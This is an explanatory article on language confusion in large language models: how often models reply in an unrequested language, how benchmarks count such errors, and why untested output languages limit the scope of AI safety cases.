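# When AI models answer in the wrong language, and what that means for the scope of safety evidence

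## What it means for a model to answer in the wrong language

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in dozens of languages. Sometimes they mistakenly use a language other than the one the user requested or implied, which is called language confusion. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) sorts these errors into three categories by size and gives a real reply as an example of each.

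The error can take up a whole reply. Given a Japanese prompt for an article of up to 1,000 characters on the effects of rowing exercise, Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote the article and its title in English. The error can also take up a line, meaning the text between two line breaks. Asked in Chinese about the everyday uses of oil, Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, began a numbered list in Chinese, switched to German in the middle of the first item, on cooking, and stayed in German to the end. The error can also be a single word. Command R, from Cohere, put the English word "would" into a Korean sentence while writing a lesson on digital citizenship for Korean primary schools, then continued in Korean.

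A Korean pupil can probably still follow a lesson that contains one stray "would", but a Japanese reader who knows no English can't understand the rowing article. Larger errors like this matter most for safety, because someone who had checked only the model's Japanese writing would know nothing about that article.

### What counts as an error

People who speak two languages often mix them naturally and on purpose when speaking or writing, which linguists call code-switching. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, give the example of an English question about why one should do a warm-up set before the main exercise, with the words for "warm-up set" and "exercise" in Korean. Marchisio and colleagues chose a separate term for the model's fault to distinguish it from this habit, but usage is not settled. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a work on the internal features of language models, calls the same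 fault "unexpected code-switching" and illustrates it with slips into Chinese, Russian and Korean, so a literature search needs to include both terms.

Foreign words can also be correct. Japanese writers routinely write "AI" in Latin letters, and product names and computer code look much the same in any language. When Marchisio and colleagues searched Arabic or Korean replies for stray English words, they left capitalised words off their search list, since many are names or acronyms, and dropped prompts that called for code. Oh and colleagues did not count names and technical terms that a reply had kept from the prompt. Under a lenient rule, a stray English noun can pass as a technical term, while under a strict one, ordinary Japanese is counted as faulty. A model's measured error rate therefore depends on the counting rule.

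A user can state the expected language, for example by ending an English prompt with "Reply in Turkish." More commonly, the user only implies it, as when someone asks a question in Hindi and expects an answer in Hindi.

An implied reply language is harder to identify when the prompt contains two languages. Oh and colleagues examined 335 conversations in mixed Korean and English from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Users named the reply language in only 45 of them, about 13%, and many of those 45 were requests for translation. In the rest, one has to infer the expected language from context. When a single sentence mixes languages, Oh and colleagues expect a reply in the matrix language, the one that supplies the sentence's grammar, so the question about the warm-up set calls for an English answer. When the instruction is in one language and the attached text in another,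 the expected language depends on the task. A Korean speaker who asks in Korean for a summary of an English article wants the summary in Korean, but if she asks in Korean for corrections to her English draft, she wants the corrected draft in English.

The researchers checked these rules with six native speakers, three of English and three of Korean, who marked which language they would expect. A prompt stayed in the set only if at least two of them agreed. That is a fairly low bar, so some of the remaining prompts may be open to dispute. The annotators agreed much more on whether a mismatch matters. For over 92% of the single-sentence prompts, they rated a reply in the wrong language "uncomfortable" or worse.

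### How a wrong-language word gets into a reply

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. The vocabulary includes tokens from all the model's languages, so a German token has some probability, usually tiny, even in the middle of a Chinese sentence.

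Developers commonly use nucleus sampling to keep very unlikely tokens out of a model's output. The software takes the smallest set of most likely tokens (the nucleus) whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold *p*, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and draws a token from the set at random. Marchisio and colleagues give a toy example in which a model continues the words "the quick brown". The model gives "fox" a probability of 0.365, "dog" 0.210, "cube" 0.156, the Chinese word for fox, 狐狸, 0.141, and "after" 0.128. If *p* is 0.75, the three most likely tokens are not enough because they add up to only 0.731, so the nucleus also includes the Chinese word, which brings the total to 0.872. After rescaling, the Chinese word has a probability of 0.141 / 0.872, or about 0.162, so roughly one draw in six would put Chinese into an English sentence. If *p* is 0.7, the first three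 tokens are enough and the Chinese word cannot appear.

The confusion point is the position at which a model produces a token from the wrong language. (*Language Confusion Gate* (2025), which proposes a way to block such tokens, uses the term more widely, for any step at which a token from another language is among the candidates, whether or not the model picks it.) The model then computes its next distribution from text that includes the wrong-language token. The reply may return to the original language, as the Korean lesson did at the token after "would", or continue in the new one, as the answer about oil did after its first German word.

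This procedure has no separate setting for the language of a reply. Older translation systems did have one, and they could still answer in the wrong language. Machine translation researchers call this off-target translation. *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation* (2020) reported that it was frequent when a system translated between two languages that had never been paired in its training. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) show a typical case in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*. Their system read a tag for the target language at the start of each input. They gave it a French sentence about an opinion poll on an Australian republic, with the tag for German, and it produced a fluent English translation.

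Chen and colleagues trained a translation system on English paired with each of ten other languages, then tested it on the 90 translation directions among those ten. On average, 29% of the translations were in the wrong language, and 77% of those were in English, the only language in every training pair. The 29% rate is for language pairs the system had not seen in training and should not be applied to chatbots. The comparison is still useful because a translation system gets one source text and an explicit tag for the target language, while a chatbot gets open-ended requests, usually with no stated language, and so has less information about which language to use.

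### Safety cases and the languages they cover

Answering in the wrong language looks like a quality defect that annoys users and is worth fixing. It also becomes a safety issue when someone argues that a system is safe based on tests in particular languages.

Such an argument, written out in full, is a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unacceptable risk in the particular setting where people will use it. Nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for a long time, and some AI developers have written them into their safety policies. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts:

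- the objectives, for example that the yearly probability of a catastrophe stays below some figure;
- the arguments that the system meets those objectives;
- the evidence for the arguments, such as test results;
- the scope, meaning the conditions under which the whole argument holds.

The scope covers the system and its safeguards, who can access it and how, and assumptions about how people will use it. In an illustrative example from Buhl and colleagues, the scope includes the model's size, its training, access for anyone with a free online account, and an automated monitor that flags misuse, but not the language of the replies. The example is only a sketch, but a developer who has tested in English could easily make the same omission, because they may not think of English as a condition.

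The omission matters because of two features of safety cases. First, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, so the system's safety is unproven in any output language the evidence doesn't cover. Second, a safety case applies to particular circumstances. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the older definition from safety engineering, in which a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". An argument made for one environment therefore does not automatically hold in another.

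Feakins and colleagues also criticize how AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case. In their view, much of this work treats a safety case as a justification written after development, in which the system counts as safe because tests found nothing bad. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. Their criticism is not about languages, but it applies to them too. If the only ground for calling a system safe is that its English replies passed the tests, the argument covers only English. A developer who could point to something in the training or the safeguards that works in every language would have a reason to extend the claim, though that reason would need its own evidence.

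A safety case that accounts for replies in the wrong language has to specify the system's declared output languages, meaning the languages in which it will reply. The resulting output-side scope claim is that the system replies only in those languages and that the safety evidence covers its replies in them. Either part can be false on its own. For example, a system declared to reply in English and French might use only those two although nobody tested its French, or it might be thoroughly tested in both and still sometimes reply in German.

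### Why a limit on users' languages is not enough

An operator cannot make a service English-only just by rejecting prompts in other languages, because an English prompt can ask for a reply in another language. In one part of their benchmark, Marchisio and colleagues used 4,500 prompts with English instructions, each asking for a reply in one of fourteen other languages. A filter that checks the language of the instructions would accept all of them. The better a model is at following instructions, the more non-English text it produces from such prompts. In more than 90% of their replies, the strongest models tested wrote every line in the requested language. These replies are not language confusion, since the user asked for them, but they still fall outside an English-only safety case.

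Language confusion can lead a model to reply in a language that nobody asked for. This appears to be rare with plain English prompts. Marchisio and colleagues tested twelve models, and for each one at least 98.5% of the replies to such prompts were English on every line. But Oh and colleagues found that English questions containing a few Korean words often drew replies in Korean, and a prompt filter that allows the occasional foreign word would let those questions through. An operator who wants to promise something about the language of replies therefore has to check or constrain the replies themselves.

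An exchange with a model can involve three different languages. The prompt language is the language of the instruction, and the output language is the language of the reply. Some recent systems, known as reasoning models, write intermediate text before they reply, and the language of that text is the reasoning language. Suppose a tenant asks a reasoning model in Arabic for a French letter to her landlord. The model works through the task in English and then writes the letter in French. The prompt language is Arabic, the reasoning language is English and the output language is French, and the tenant gets the letter she wanted.

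The example is invented, but real models can reason in one language and reply in another. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave several models mathematics problems in eight languages and told them to think and answer in the language of the problem. On the Arabic problems, one of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, never reasoned in Arabic at any level of difficulty and used English instead. Yet its final answers were in the requested language at least 90% of the time for each of the eight languages, even on the hardest problems.

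A tester can change one of these languages without changing the others. Translating a set of dangerous requests into Arabic changes the prompt language, but some of the replies may come back in English. A report that a model "passed safety tests in Arabic" is therefore ambiguous unless we know what language the replies were in. In the example of the tenant's letter, tests that covered replies in Arabic and English would have missed the third language, the one she reads out to her landlord. The general question is what safety tests of replies in one language show about replies in another.

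## Measuring how often a model uses the wrong language

An operator who promises that a model will reply in the right language needs to know its wrong-language rate, the share of its replies that contain any language confusion. This rate depends on how confusion is counted, which prompts are used, and how the tester generates the replies. Published tests differ in all three, so a model can look nearly faultless in one test and poor in another.

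### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Much of the research uses the Language Confusion Benchmark, a set of prompts and a scoring method that Marchisio and colleagues released in 2024. It covers nine languages that use Latin letters (English, French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Turkish, Indonesian and Vietnamese) and six that use other scripts (Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian).

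The monolingual part has 2,600 prompts in which the user writes in one language and expects a reply in the same one. A typical prompt asks in Chinese how to clean and look after chopsticks. Most of these prompts come from public collections, and native speakers wrote new ones in Spanish, French, Japanese and Korean. The cross-lingual part has 4,500 English prompts that ask for a reply in another language. The researchers put this request before the rest of the prompt, after it or inside it, as in "Generate an essay in Korean".

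Language identification tools, which guess what language a text is in, do badly on short or unusual text, so besides the prompts for code, the researchers dropped those that call for a one-word answer, a list or an equation. They also dropped questions about topics such as American presidents and national parks, because a correct Korean answer might contain English names. These cuts make the count more reliable, but people do ask chatbots for lists and code, and the scores don't cover those requests.

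Each model writes a reply of at most 100 tokens to every prompt. The sampling settings are cautious, with a nucleus threshold of 0.75 and a temperature of 0.3. (Temperature controls how much the random draw favours likely tokens, and a low value makes unlikely tokens rarer still.)

Software then checks each reply twice. The first check splits the reply at the line breaks and runs fastText, a language identification tool, on every line of more than four words. If fastText assigns any of these lines to the wrong language, the reply fails.

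The second check looks for single stray words, which off-the-shelf tools can't identify. Language models that attempted this in earlier work scored only 79 to 86 out of 100 on F1, a measure that accounts for both misses and false alarms. Marchisio and colleagues, who cite that work, judged these scores too low and used two shortcuts instead. In the six languages with non-Latin scripts, the software searches for English words from a standard dictionary file. In the nine languages with Latin letters, it searches for any character from another script. This search would catch one of their real examples, in which a model began the Spanish word *epígrafes* (captions) and finished it with two Chinese characters.

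### Turning the checks into pass rates

The benchmark's main score is the line-level pass rate (LPR):

LPR = replies in which every line is in the expected language ÷ all replies

The word-level pass rate (WPR) covers only the replies that passed the line check:

WPR = replies that pass the line check and have no stray word ÷ replies that pass the line check

A reply with a whole English paragraph would fail the word check as well, so leaving it out of WPR keeps the two kinds of error apart. The language confusion pass rate (LCPR) combines the two scores as a harmonic mean, a type of average that stays close to the lower number:

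LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR ÷ (LPR + WPR)

Marchisio and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that answers one of 100 Arabic prompts in Arabic and the other 99 in English. Its LPR is 1%, but its WPR is 100% because WPR counts only the Arabic reply, which has no stray English words. An ordinary average would be about 50%, which is far too high for a model that hardly ever answers in Arabic. The harmonic mean is 2 × 0.01 × 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 2%.

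The harmonic mean (LCPR) is useful for ranking models, but it is not a share of replies and should not be quoted as one in a safety argument. The share of replies with no detected error of either kind is LPR × WPR, so the wrong-language rate under the benchmark's rules is 1 − LPR × WPR. For Chinese prompts, Mixtral 8x7B had an LPR of 45.5% and a WPR of 64.7%. The product is 29.4%, so about 71% of its replies had at least one detected error. Reading its LCPR of 53.4% as the share of clean replies would put that error rate at only about 47%.

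### What the 2024 models scored

The table gives average scores, in percent, for seven of the twelve models in the original test. LPR is averaged over all the languages tested, and WPR over the six with non-Latin scripts.

| Model | Monolingual LPR | Cross-lingual LPR | Monolingual WPR | Cross-lingual WPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 | 99.5 | 95.0 |
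| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.0 | 69.0 | 73.7 | 68.2 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 | 98.4 | 93.8 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 | 96.3 | 94.0 |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3 | 95.4 | 99.8 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 | 99.7 | 98.1 |

These models are now old, and the table is mainly useful for showing how such scores behave. Scores can change sharply from one version to the next: Llama 3 failed more than half the monolingual prompts, while Llama 3.1 failed one in a hundred. A good monolingual score also doesn't reliably predict a good cross-lingual one. Command R passed 98.6% of the monolingual prompts but only 68.1% of the cross-lingual ones, and GPT-4o failed about one monolingual prompt in 90 but one cross-lingual prompt in 13. An operator whose users write in English and ask for text in other languages should look at the cross-lingual score.

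Averages over languages hide even larger differences. Llama 3's average of 46.0% includes scores of 100% for English, 98.3% for Spanish, 8.0% for Chinese and 0.0% for Korean. If a safety argument declares particular output languages, only the scores for those languages matter.

A low score can also come from an error by the language detector. Eight of the twelve models averaged above 98% on the monolingual prompts, and all eight scored lowest in Indonesian, between 92% and 97%. Indonesian is very close to Malay, so fastText may have mistaken Indonesian replies for Malay. The models may also have mixed in some Malay. Someone who reads Indonesian could find out by checking the failed replies.

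Scores also vary between runs of the same model. Marchisio and colleagues ran Command R+ through the monolingual prompts five times, and its average LPR stayed between 99.1% and 99.5%. In Indonesian alone it ranged from 95% to 99%, so a gap of a few points between two models in one language may be due to chance.

### Rates for commercial models in late 2025

In *Language Confusion Gate* (October 2025), researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team tested fourteen commercial models. They chose not to use the Language Confusion Benchmark because some of its prompts legitimately call for mixing languages and its detector sometimes misidentifies the language.

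The researchers used translation instead, because reference translations show whether foreign letters belong in the answer. They took English sentences with references in languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, kept those whose references contained no Latin letters, and named the set FLORES-NO-LATIN. Any Latin letter in the model's translation of these sentences counts as an error, as does any Chinese or Japanese character. The rates below are the percentages of replies with at least one such character.

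| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.04 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.04 | 1.24 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.14 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4 | 0.18 | 1.21 |
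| Doubao 1.6 | 0.99 | 1.74 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.92 | 4.68 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 2.27 | 5.07 |

The Qwen team's own models had the highest rates of Latin letters, so the test does not seem biased in their favor. DeepSeek's rates rose from one version to the next, so an operator can't assume an update will make fewer errors. All the percentages in the table are consistent with a test of about 2,820 replies per model. If that is right, Claude Sonnet 4's 0.35% is ten replies and each 0.04% is a single reply. These counts are too small to rank the best models.

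The two columns can't be added, because one reply can contain both kinds of character. For GPT-5-Chat, the share of replies with either fault is between 0.67% and 1.24%.

These rates also cannot be compared with LPR, because the two tests set different tasks and count different errors. The LPR benchmark asks for open-ended writing in fourteen languages, while the translation test asks for a translation of a given text into a handful. One Latin letter is enough to fail a translation, but a reply with a stray English word can pass the line check if fastText still identifies the line correctly. In the other direction, a Russian word in a Korean translation adds to neither column. Subtracting GPT-5-Chat's 0.67% from 100 gives 99.33%, but comparing that with GPT-4o's cross-lingual LPR of 92.4% does not show that errors fell more than tenfold.

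Even under one counting rule, models can rank differently on different tasks. The Qwen team also counted Chinese and Japanese characters in answers to INCLUDE, a set of knowledge and reasoning questions in Arabic, Hebrew, Greek, Russian and Vietnamese. Llama 3.1 8B had three times the rate of Qwen3-30B on the translations (3.0% against 1.0%), but Qwen3-30B had more than twice the rate of Llama on the INCLUDE questions (2.21% against 0.87%). A published rate therefore describes a model on a particular task, so an operator with a newer model or a different task will have to measure again.

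### Language Confusion Entropy

A pass rate records that a reply failed, but not how. A Korean reply with two German lines counts the same as one with a German line and a Russian line. In *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed Language Confusion Entropy to measure this spread across languages. They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied translation systems. Entropy is a standard measure of how evenly something is spread over several possibilities, and it is zero when everything falls into one of them.

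The method first identifies the language of every line, or of every word, and works out the share *p*(*x*) of the text in each language *x*. It then sorts the languages into expected and unexpected ones and adds up two sums:

H = − Σ (1 − *p*(*x*)) log *p*(*x*) over the expected languages − Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) over the unexpected languages

Suppose a user asks a question in Korean, and 90% of the lines in the reply are Korean and 10% are English. With natural logarithms, the Korean term is 0.1 × 0.105, or about 0.01, and the English term is 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.23, so H is about 0.24. If the 10% not in Korean is half English and half Chinese, H rises to about 0.31. Both replies fail the line check, but the second has a higher H because its wrong-language lines are split between two languages.

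On the benchmark's replies, line-level entropy mostly agrees with LPR. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.83 between the two, where −1 would mean that higher entropy always went with a lower pass rate. They present entropy as a complement to pass rates.

In a safety argument, low entropy can't show that a model answered in the right language, because a reply entirely in the wrong language can also have low entropy. If a Korean question gets an all-English reply, English has a share of 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is 0, it adds nothing to the entropy. Korean has a share of 0, whose logarithm is undefined, and the published values suggest that the calculation leaves such languages out. Llama 2 70B Instruct had a monolingual line-level entropy of 0.055 for Spanish and 0.050 for Korean, which makes it look about equally good in both languages, but its line-level pass rate (LPR)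 was 95.7% for Spanish and 0.0% for Korean.

The cross-lingual part has a second problem. Chen and colleagues count both the requested language and the language of the instruction as expected. The instruction is always in English, so English text never counts as unexpected, even when the user asked for German.

For a safety argument, the most useful part of the method is each language's share of the output, which is used to calculate the entropy. Two models may each use the wrong language in 2% of replies, one always switching to English and the other to any of a dozen languages. If the safety tests covered only English, they cover the language of all the first model's wrong-language replies, but not of most of the second's. The pass rate and the entropy should therefore come with a table of which languages appeared and how often.

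### Choosing the counting rule

Whether to count English as an error affects the measured rate more than any other choice. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to stop mixing languages, tested four small open models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese on five sets of prompts and scored them both ways. It reported the response pass rate, the share of replies without any wrong-language words. The average was 96.68% when English was treated as neutral and 63.27% when it counted as an error. The gap was widest on general-knowledge questions in the target language, where the pass rate fell from 98.15% to 43.66%.

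The rule for counting English can even reverse whether a fix appears to work. Choo and colleagues compared several methods, including supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers). Fine-tuning raised the pass rate from 96.68% to 99.14% when English counted as neutral, but lowered it from 63.27% to 47.20% when English counted as an error.

Choo and colleagues think the neutral rule is closer to real use, since English turns up naturally in abbreviations, technical terms and headings. That is a fair argument about user experience, but the neutral rule also accepts a reply written entirely in English to a Korean question. Anyone making a safety argument limited to Korean has to count that reply as an error. The right rule therefore depends on the declared output languages. If the operator has declared English and tested it, the neutral rule measures how often replies use an undeclared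 language. Otherwise, English has to count as an error, except in names and established terms. The operator should publish the list of exceptions, because readers can't interpret the rate without it.

The measured rate also depends on whether one counts replies, lines or words. On the cross-lingual prompts, Marchisio and colleagues found that 53.4% of the lines Llama 3 wrote were in the right language, but only 30.3% of its replies were right on every line. Counting words gives an even higher figure. Choo and colleagues report a "word pass rate", the share of all words that are in the right language, and the untreated models averaged 99.92% with English neutral. The benchmark uses the same abbreviation, WPR, for a share of replies, so the two figures can't be compared. The reply is the natural unit for a scope claim, because users receive whole replies and one line in an untested language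 is enough to put a reply outside the evidence. Shares of lines or words are still worth reporting because they show how large the errors are.

Longer replies are more likely to contain an error because the model has more chances to make one. Suppose 98% of replies are entirely in the right language after 100 tokens, and the risk is the same in each further hundred. After 1,000 tokens, about 82% would still be free of errors (0.98¹⁰). This is only a rough guide, since the risk may change over the course of a reply, but a rate from 100-token replies should not be used in a claim about a service that writes whole reports. Capping the number of tokens doesn't fix the amount of text either. As Marchisio and colleagues point out, models divide text into tokens differently, some stop early, and a model that writes less has fewer chances to slip. To compare models fairly, a tester could report errors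 per thousand words next to the share of faulty replies. For a claim about a particular service, the test replies should be as long as the ones its users get.

Short lines need a separate rule. The benchmark's line check skips lines of four words or fewer because fastText is unreliable on them, so it often misses headings, list items and brief refusals. Choo and colleagues instead check each word's script, which works at any length, but they exempt words that start with a capital letter. An English heading such as "Cardiovascular Benefits" above a Japanese paragraph therefore passes their check even when English counts as an error. A tester could join consecutive short lines before running fastText, or have someone read them.

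### Errors that the checks miss

The table shows how each rule treats five kinds of error, assuming that any stray word is in lower case if its script has capitals.

| Error | Line check (LPR) | Word check (WPR) | FLORES-NO-LATIN characters | Script check, English neutral | Script check, English an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean expected, whole reply in English | caught | left out of the count | caught | missed | caught |
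| One English word in a Korean sentence | usually missed | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| One Ukrainian word in a Korean sentence | usually missed | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| One Chinese word in a Japanese sentence | usually missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| One English word in a French sentence | usually missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |

Choo and colleagues show Llama 3.1 8B answering a Korean prompt with a reply that includes Ukrainian words. The benchmark's word check would miss those words because it searches Korean text only for English.

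The last two rows have the same cause. Apart from fastText, all of these checks detect a foreign word by its letters or by an English word list that the benchmark applies only to non-Latin scripts. French and English share an alphabet, and Japanese uses Chinese characters, so the letters don't reveal a stray word. fastText can tell French from English when a whole line changes language, but not when a single word does. Marchisio and colleagues say that word-level errors are rarer in languages with Latin letters, and GPT-4o's monolingual WPR in those languages was 99.8%. But the check behind that figure would pass a French reply with an English word in every sentence, provided fastText still classified each line as French. *Language Confusion Gate* acknowledges the same weakness in its method for blocking wrong-language tokens, which can't distinguish Spanish from English.

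Chen and colleagues tried to close this gap by running a language identification tool, Lingua, on each word, which in principle would find an English word in a French sentence. This method seems to produce many false alarms. On the monolingual prompts, GPT-4 Turbo had a word-level entropy of 0.87 for French and 0.01 for Korean, although more than 99% of its replies in French and all of those in Korean passed the line check. The values for Spanish, Italian and Portuguese were about as high as for French. Related languages share many short words, such as "la" and "animal", and a tool that checks one word at a time has to guess which language it belongs to. The Korean value is low because hardly any other language uses the Korean alphabet.

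For languages that share a script, someone who reads the language has to check a sample of replies, including some that passed the automatic check. Choo and colleagues reviewed 10,937 cases that their detector had flagged and found only nine false alarms. They consider missed errors practically impossible because every character has a fixed script. That is true for a Ukrainian word in a Korean reply, but their detector would miss English words in a French reply because both languages use the Latin script.

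## Testing under the conditions of real use

Most of the scores so far come from short prompts, each a single message in one language with one simple task. Real users send long requests, paste in documents, mix languages and change language halfway through a conversation. Models that look nearly faultless on the short prompts often do much worse under these conditions.

### Harder requests and buried instructions

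The Language Confusion Benchmark already shows part of the problem. Its cross-lingual prompts come from three sources. Okapi contains simple instructions that a language model wrote, and ShareGPT contains people's opening messages to ChatGPT. For the third set, Marchisio and colleagues had people write more complex prompts. In one, the model must extract the statistical techniques from a text, write five fill-in-the-blanks questions and summarise the text in 100 words, all in Turkish. The median complex prompt has 159 words, against 15 for Okapi and 18 for ShareGPT. The table gives the line-level pass rate (LPR) in percent for each set.

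| Model | Okapi | ShareGPT | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 98.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4 | 97.6 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 85.3 | 91.0 | 67.7 |
| Command R | 75.6 | 89.7 | 39.0 |

GPT-4o's overall score of 92.4% is an average of two scores near 97.5% and a score of 82.1% on complex prompts, where it failed more than one in six. The monolingual part of the benchmark has no complex prompts, so it doesn't test how a model handles a complex request written entirely in Spanish, for example.

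Prompt length, rather than complexity, could be the cause. Marchisio and colleagues sorted the complex prompts by length into three equal groups and found no clear pattern, so they attributed the effect to complexity. Command R+'s results support that explanation, with 82.1% on the shortest third, 74.8% on the middle third and 79.8% on the longest. GPT-4's results support it less well, since they fell from 89.3% on the shortest third to about 72% on the other two. Length may matter for some models, or GPT-4's longer prompts may have been harder in other ways. Even the shortest complex prompts, at 21 to 65 words, are longer than a typical simple one, so the comparison doesn't fully separate length from complexity.

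The position of the language instruction matters too. Command R passed 86.7% of the prompts when a separate instruction, such as "Reply in French", came at the start and 85.1% when it came at the end, but only 69.0% when the request itself named the language. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4 (93.0%, 95.0% and 91.7%). All three of Command R's scores are above its overall cross-lingual score of 68.1%, so this comparison must leave out some of the prompts and is better evidence about position than about how often the model fails.

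### Messages that mix two languages

In all these prompts the user names the reply language or writes in only one language. Oh and colleagues tested messages that mix Korean and English, where the model has to work out the reply language. Their benchmark has 537 simple prompts, which are questions in one language with a few nouns in the other, and 1,110 complex ones, which pair an instruction in one language with a text in the other. GPT-4o produced the mixed sentences, so they may be more regular than what people type. The researchers also turned requests such as "write an essay" into questions, because annotators in a pilot expected different reply languages depending on whether the word "essay" was in English or Korean.

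The five models tested were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and three open models with 32 billion parameters each (Qwen 2.5, EXAONE 4 and OLMo 3.1). Overall, the models replied in the expected language to between 60.9% and 85.8% of the simple prompts and between 57.9% and 68.0% of the complex ones. All five came close to 100% when the prompt named the reply language, so they were able to write in the right language even though they often didn't.

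Most of the errors were failures to reply in English. Simple prompts built on Korean grammar got replies in Korean at least 97% of the time, but English sentences containing a few Korean words got replies in English much less often. The researchers found the same pattern with Chinese and Indonesian words, although no native speakers checked the expected language for those two. The table gives the percentage of English questions containing words from each language that got a reply in English.

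| Model | Korean words added | Chinese words added | Indonesian words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.2 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5 | 8.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 71.7 | 79.4 | 44.4 |
| EXAONE 4 | 49.0 | 67.7 | 68.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 54.3 | 32.5 | 31.5 |

Oh and colleagues give slightly different Korean figures elsewhere in the same work (24.4% for GPT-5.1, for example), so gaps of a few points mean little, but the main result doesn't depend on them.

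The models were significantly more likely to reply in the language of the prompt's last word, whatever that word's role in the sentence. The language of the first word had no comparable effect. A tester should therefore try the same question with the foreign word in different positions.

The scoring was lenient. A reply passed if most of its sentences were in the expected language, and in tasks such as editing a draft, the scoring ignored introductory lines like "Here is the revised draft". Someone checking a scope claim would have to count those lines and any text in a third language. When the user wrote mainly in Korean, an average of 5.4% of replies contained a sentence in an unrelated language and 2.5% contained stray characters, such as Russian or Japanese ones.

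Oh and colleagues tried several fixes. Asking the models to decide on the language before answering often made things worse. On average, more than 92% of replies were in the language the model had decided on, so the models usually went wrong in choosing the language. The researchers also added a rule for choosing the language to the system prompt, an operator's standing instructions for a conversation. On the English questions with Korean words, the rule raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 21.7% to 96.5% and GPT-5.1's from 24.4% to 41.5%, but lowered Qwen 2.5's from 75.2% to 26.0%.

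Training helped OLMo more moderately. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely, with 1,079 pairs in which one reply was in the right language. When English questions contained Korean words, the share of replies in English rose by eight or nine points. It rose more when they contained Chinese words, which the training had not included. On complex prompts, the score rose from 77.8% to 84.0% when the instruction was in Korean and the text in English, but fell from 47.9% to 43.8% when the instruction was in English and the text in Korean.

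### Conversations that change language

Users also switch language between messages. In *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026) translated 182 English conversations of 3 to 19 turns into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. They then changed the language of only the user's last message and checked whether the reply was in that language. The table gives the percentage of replies that were.

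| Model | From English into another language (average of four) | From another language into English (average of four) | From Spanish into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3 | 73.8 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3 | 51.9 | 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| Command R+ | 89.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Kim and colleagues describe GPT-5 as "query-following" and Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ as "context-anchoring", meaning that the latter two stay with the language of the earlier conversation. The second label fits only half of the results, since both models readily left English when the user did but almost never returned to it. Similarly, Oh and colleagues found that a few foreign words were enough to pull replies away from English. Claude Opus 4.5 was also inconsistent between languages other than English, following a switch from Spanish to Arabic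 81.3% of the time but a switch from Arabic to Spanish only 19.2% of the time.

Conversation length mattered for some models. Gemini 3 Pro followed the switch to English in 82.4% of conversations with three to five turns and in 60.9% of those with eleven or more. GPT-5 stayed between 93.9% and 97.2% at every length. But good results on one kind of mixing don't carry over to another. GPT-5.1, a later version, did badly on the English questions with Korean words.

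Switching language had little effect on whether the answers were correct, so a test of answer quality wouldn't reveal which language a model had used. The conversations were ready-made, and each model wrote only the last reply. A live conversation could go differently, because a wrong-language reply becomes part of the history for the next reply.

### Examples written in another language

Operators often put sample questions and answers in a prompt as examples of good replies. These can closely resemble earlier turns in the conversation, and their language can affect the reply. When Marchisio and colleagues gave Command R one sample exchange in a different language from the test question, its monolingual LPR fell from 98.6% to 68.3%.

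The average hides wide variation, and adding an example to a prompt can help one service and badly harm another. French barely moved, from 99.3% to 98.3%, while Spanish fell from 95.7% to 83.2%, Chinese from 98.5% to 17.0%, and English from 99.5% to 5.5%. Plain English prompts had looked like the safest case, but after one foreign-language example, almost none of the English questions got a fully English reply. On the cross-lingual prompts, an example raised the score from 68.1% to 82.9%, probably because it showed the model following an instruction about language.

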